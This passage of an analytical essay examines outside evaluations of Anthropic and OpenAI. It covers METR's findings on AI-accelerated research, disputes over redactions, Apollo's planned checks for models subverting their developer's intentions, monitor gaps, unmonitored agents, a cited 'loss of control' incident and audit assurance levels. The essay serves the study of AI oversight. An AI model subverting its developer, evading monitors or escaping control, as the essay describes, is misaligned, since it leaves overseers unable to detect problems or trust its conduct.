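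METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But much of the published evidence for AI's role is self-reported by Anthropic's staff. In informal polls and interviews, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

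A figure of 12 is hard to reconcile with progress that has only doubled. Staff may overestimate the benefit, or something other than their working time may limit the research. In its May review, METR had itself dismissed an Anthropic staff survey as weak evidence about overall risk. This was partly because of the survey's small sample and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR may well have stronger evidence for its figure of 80%, but the public can't see it.

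### Two versions of the August risk report

METR also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic had published in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the real figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

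The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it misled readers because "not yet by a factor of 2" could also mean 1.2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Nobody could have established this without the private version, so this case is good evidence that deep access can catch statements that are literally true but misleading.

The difference also mattered for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets thresholds for this kind of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a personal comment on the November assessment, saying it looked to her as though Anthropic had already crossed the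 threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### The redactions

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

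In October, Anthropic said it could require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, but the terms for the November report, three weeks later, let it redact "any non-public information." In both cases METR may tell readers about the redactions. For the November report, it could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended heavily on redacted material.

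Anthropic did not break its October promise, however, because the November assessment came from a separate agreement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the work began well before the embedded evaluator scheme and was not part of it. We therefore can't judge from the November report how well the October terms work. Those terms may make little difference for a question like this one. Anthropic has named details of training and computing power as examples of commercially sensitive information, and if its narrow categories cover those, it could still remove much of the same evidence.

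METR had much less trouble with this problem in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The most likely reason is that a company can usually let others read about its agents' misbehaviour without helping its competitors, whereas evidence about why its research has sped up would come close to telling them how to do the same.

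ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

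This is a reasonable argument for withholding some technical details, but it also suits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and would have wanted to keep those details from its rivals anyway. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions safety alone would justify. METR saw the material, so its opinion on that would be worth more than either side's general arguments.

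As a result, readers can't check the most worrying part of the report. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it got more detailed information. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Since more detail kept changing METR's view, other experts with the same detail might disagree with its final one.

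The safety argument is also much weaker as a reason not to show the evidence to a few people in confidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic declined, giving the same reason as McCandlish. Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that a case for withholding material from publication does not rule out sharing it confidentially with a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

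Byrne's reasoning is sound. Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the same material. It could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would be less careful with it, but could then propose a reader both sides trust, such as a technical adviser who reads the report at Anthropic's offices.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators will see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

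The agreement with Apollo is the one with the most public detail. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while in use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

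Apollo will publish two reports, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If the records are unclear, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer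 said.

Such a rule is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for every remark, but it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over testimony. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams as well. METR's October proposal for private staff interviews would have partly solved this problem, because people may be more candid when their employer hasn't picked them to be interviewed.

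Apollo said that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, later said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at a group called Nightingale thought that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

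Even with a scope that narrow, Apollo could find evidence against its four claims, because one clear case of subversion would be enough, but it would struggle to support them. The third claim, for instance, covers everything OpenAI's models have done inside the company, and records from part of one model's training can't establish that. If Apollo's reports contain no bad news, how reassuring that is depends on how much of the company's activity they covered.

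METR's agreement with OpenAI has a similar limit but gives METR more freedom within it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed in October. METR had argued that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second test of how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

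Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. It has said its pilot did not provide employee-level access.

Goodfire's work for OpenAI may well make its models safer, but it is hardly an independent assessment. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

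Mowshowitz's overall verdict seems fair. He welcomes the agreements because the four partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but he thinks they fall short of what Altman promised in September.

### From access to assurance

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) aptly describes what these cases have in common. Access lets an evaluator see things, but the people who have to rely on a claim need evidence that supports it. The Hugging Face team could see a huge number of records but didn't have enough time to read them. METR had enough access to form a view in November, but could show readers only part of what had persuaded it. Even an evaluator who can see everything may choose a poor test, as can happen with any benchmark.

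Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for telling readers how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely more heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it looks at risks across the whole company.
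- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still fewer assumptions for granted. At AAL-4, auditors can rule out the possibility that the company deceived them in any way that matters.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every agent inside the company. At a low level, an auditor might test the monitor the developer provides. At a higher level, the auditor would check the company's records and interview staff to find out whether any agents run unmonitored. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to rule out forged records.

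Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and recommend pilots to help make them so. METR's November assessment seems closer to AAL-2 than most earlier work, because it covered how Anthropic does research and compared a public statement with private data. But Anthropic provided the data, so METR could not rule out that something important was missing. The OpenAI pilots examine some records in depth, but most cover too little of the company for AAL-2.

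Under the same proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Companies would offer standard terms so that they couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's four agreements, by contrast, set different limits for each assessor. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own measures, and companies to share unredacted reports with their boards and sometimes with regulators. Byrne's request would have been less unusual under that arrangement.

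They also recommend a non-profit body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of public companies in the United States. The body would need the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain business or influence if audits became normal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to choose overseers from outside those organizations.

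Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to be published with the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when those no longer hold. METR's estimate describes October 2026, and if METR is right about the pace of progress, the estimate could be badly out of date within a few months.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

OpenAI says its agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic has signed the accord too. Because the accord is voluntary, a company can decide for itself whether an arrangement is good enough. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met this commitment, even though it has not met Altman's broader promise.

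The law can change who controls the evidence. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a model even if the developer has not invited an evaluator. The EU Code's requirement to use outside evaluators is weaker, because developers still choose the evaluators and can sometimes go without them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law as passed does not require them to hire any.

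Courts are another source of independent scrutiny. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November agreements. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control." In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff answer questions under oath, which no voluntary assessor can do. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, takes years, and covers only what the state has to prove. An assessor already inside the company can notice a problem before anyone knows there are grounds to sue.

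### No university on the list

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a university as an evaluator. OpenAI chose two non-profits and two companies. Anthropic lists METR, SecureBio and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

University researchers helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so they have a say in how audits should work, but they have no part in these audits.

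Specialist evaluators can handle urgent safety checks, but several tasks left undone in the cases above would take longer than an engagement of a few months.

One is research on methods. The Hugging Face team had to rely on AI agents whose judgement it didn't trust, and had no good way to follow what a large group of agents was doing. Somebody needs to find out how often AI analysts miss important facts in records like these, and how to catch their mistakes. This would suit a doctoral thesis, and it would need real records from a developer.

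A university team could also properly measure how much AI helps researchers, which Anthropic's staff estimated at a factor of 12 in informal polls. The team could randomly assign research tasks to people with and without the newest model, then compare how long the tasks take and how good the results are. Anthropic would have to provide the model and the staff time, and the trial would probably take longer than METR's eleven weeks.

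A third is to check AECI's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what people are worried about. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how closely progress on them tracks progress on open-ended research.

Universities could also provide a second opinion. Two groups that read the same redacted evidence might reach different conclusions about bottlenecks or AI's share of the acceleration, and the public could use the size of their disagreement to judge how far to trust either one. So far, METR is the only group outside Anthropic known to have seen that evidence.

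Anthropic's second tier would suit such projects better than its first. A doctoral student can't easily build a thesis on work that a company may stop them from publishing, but could accept narrow redactions if free to disclose them to readers.
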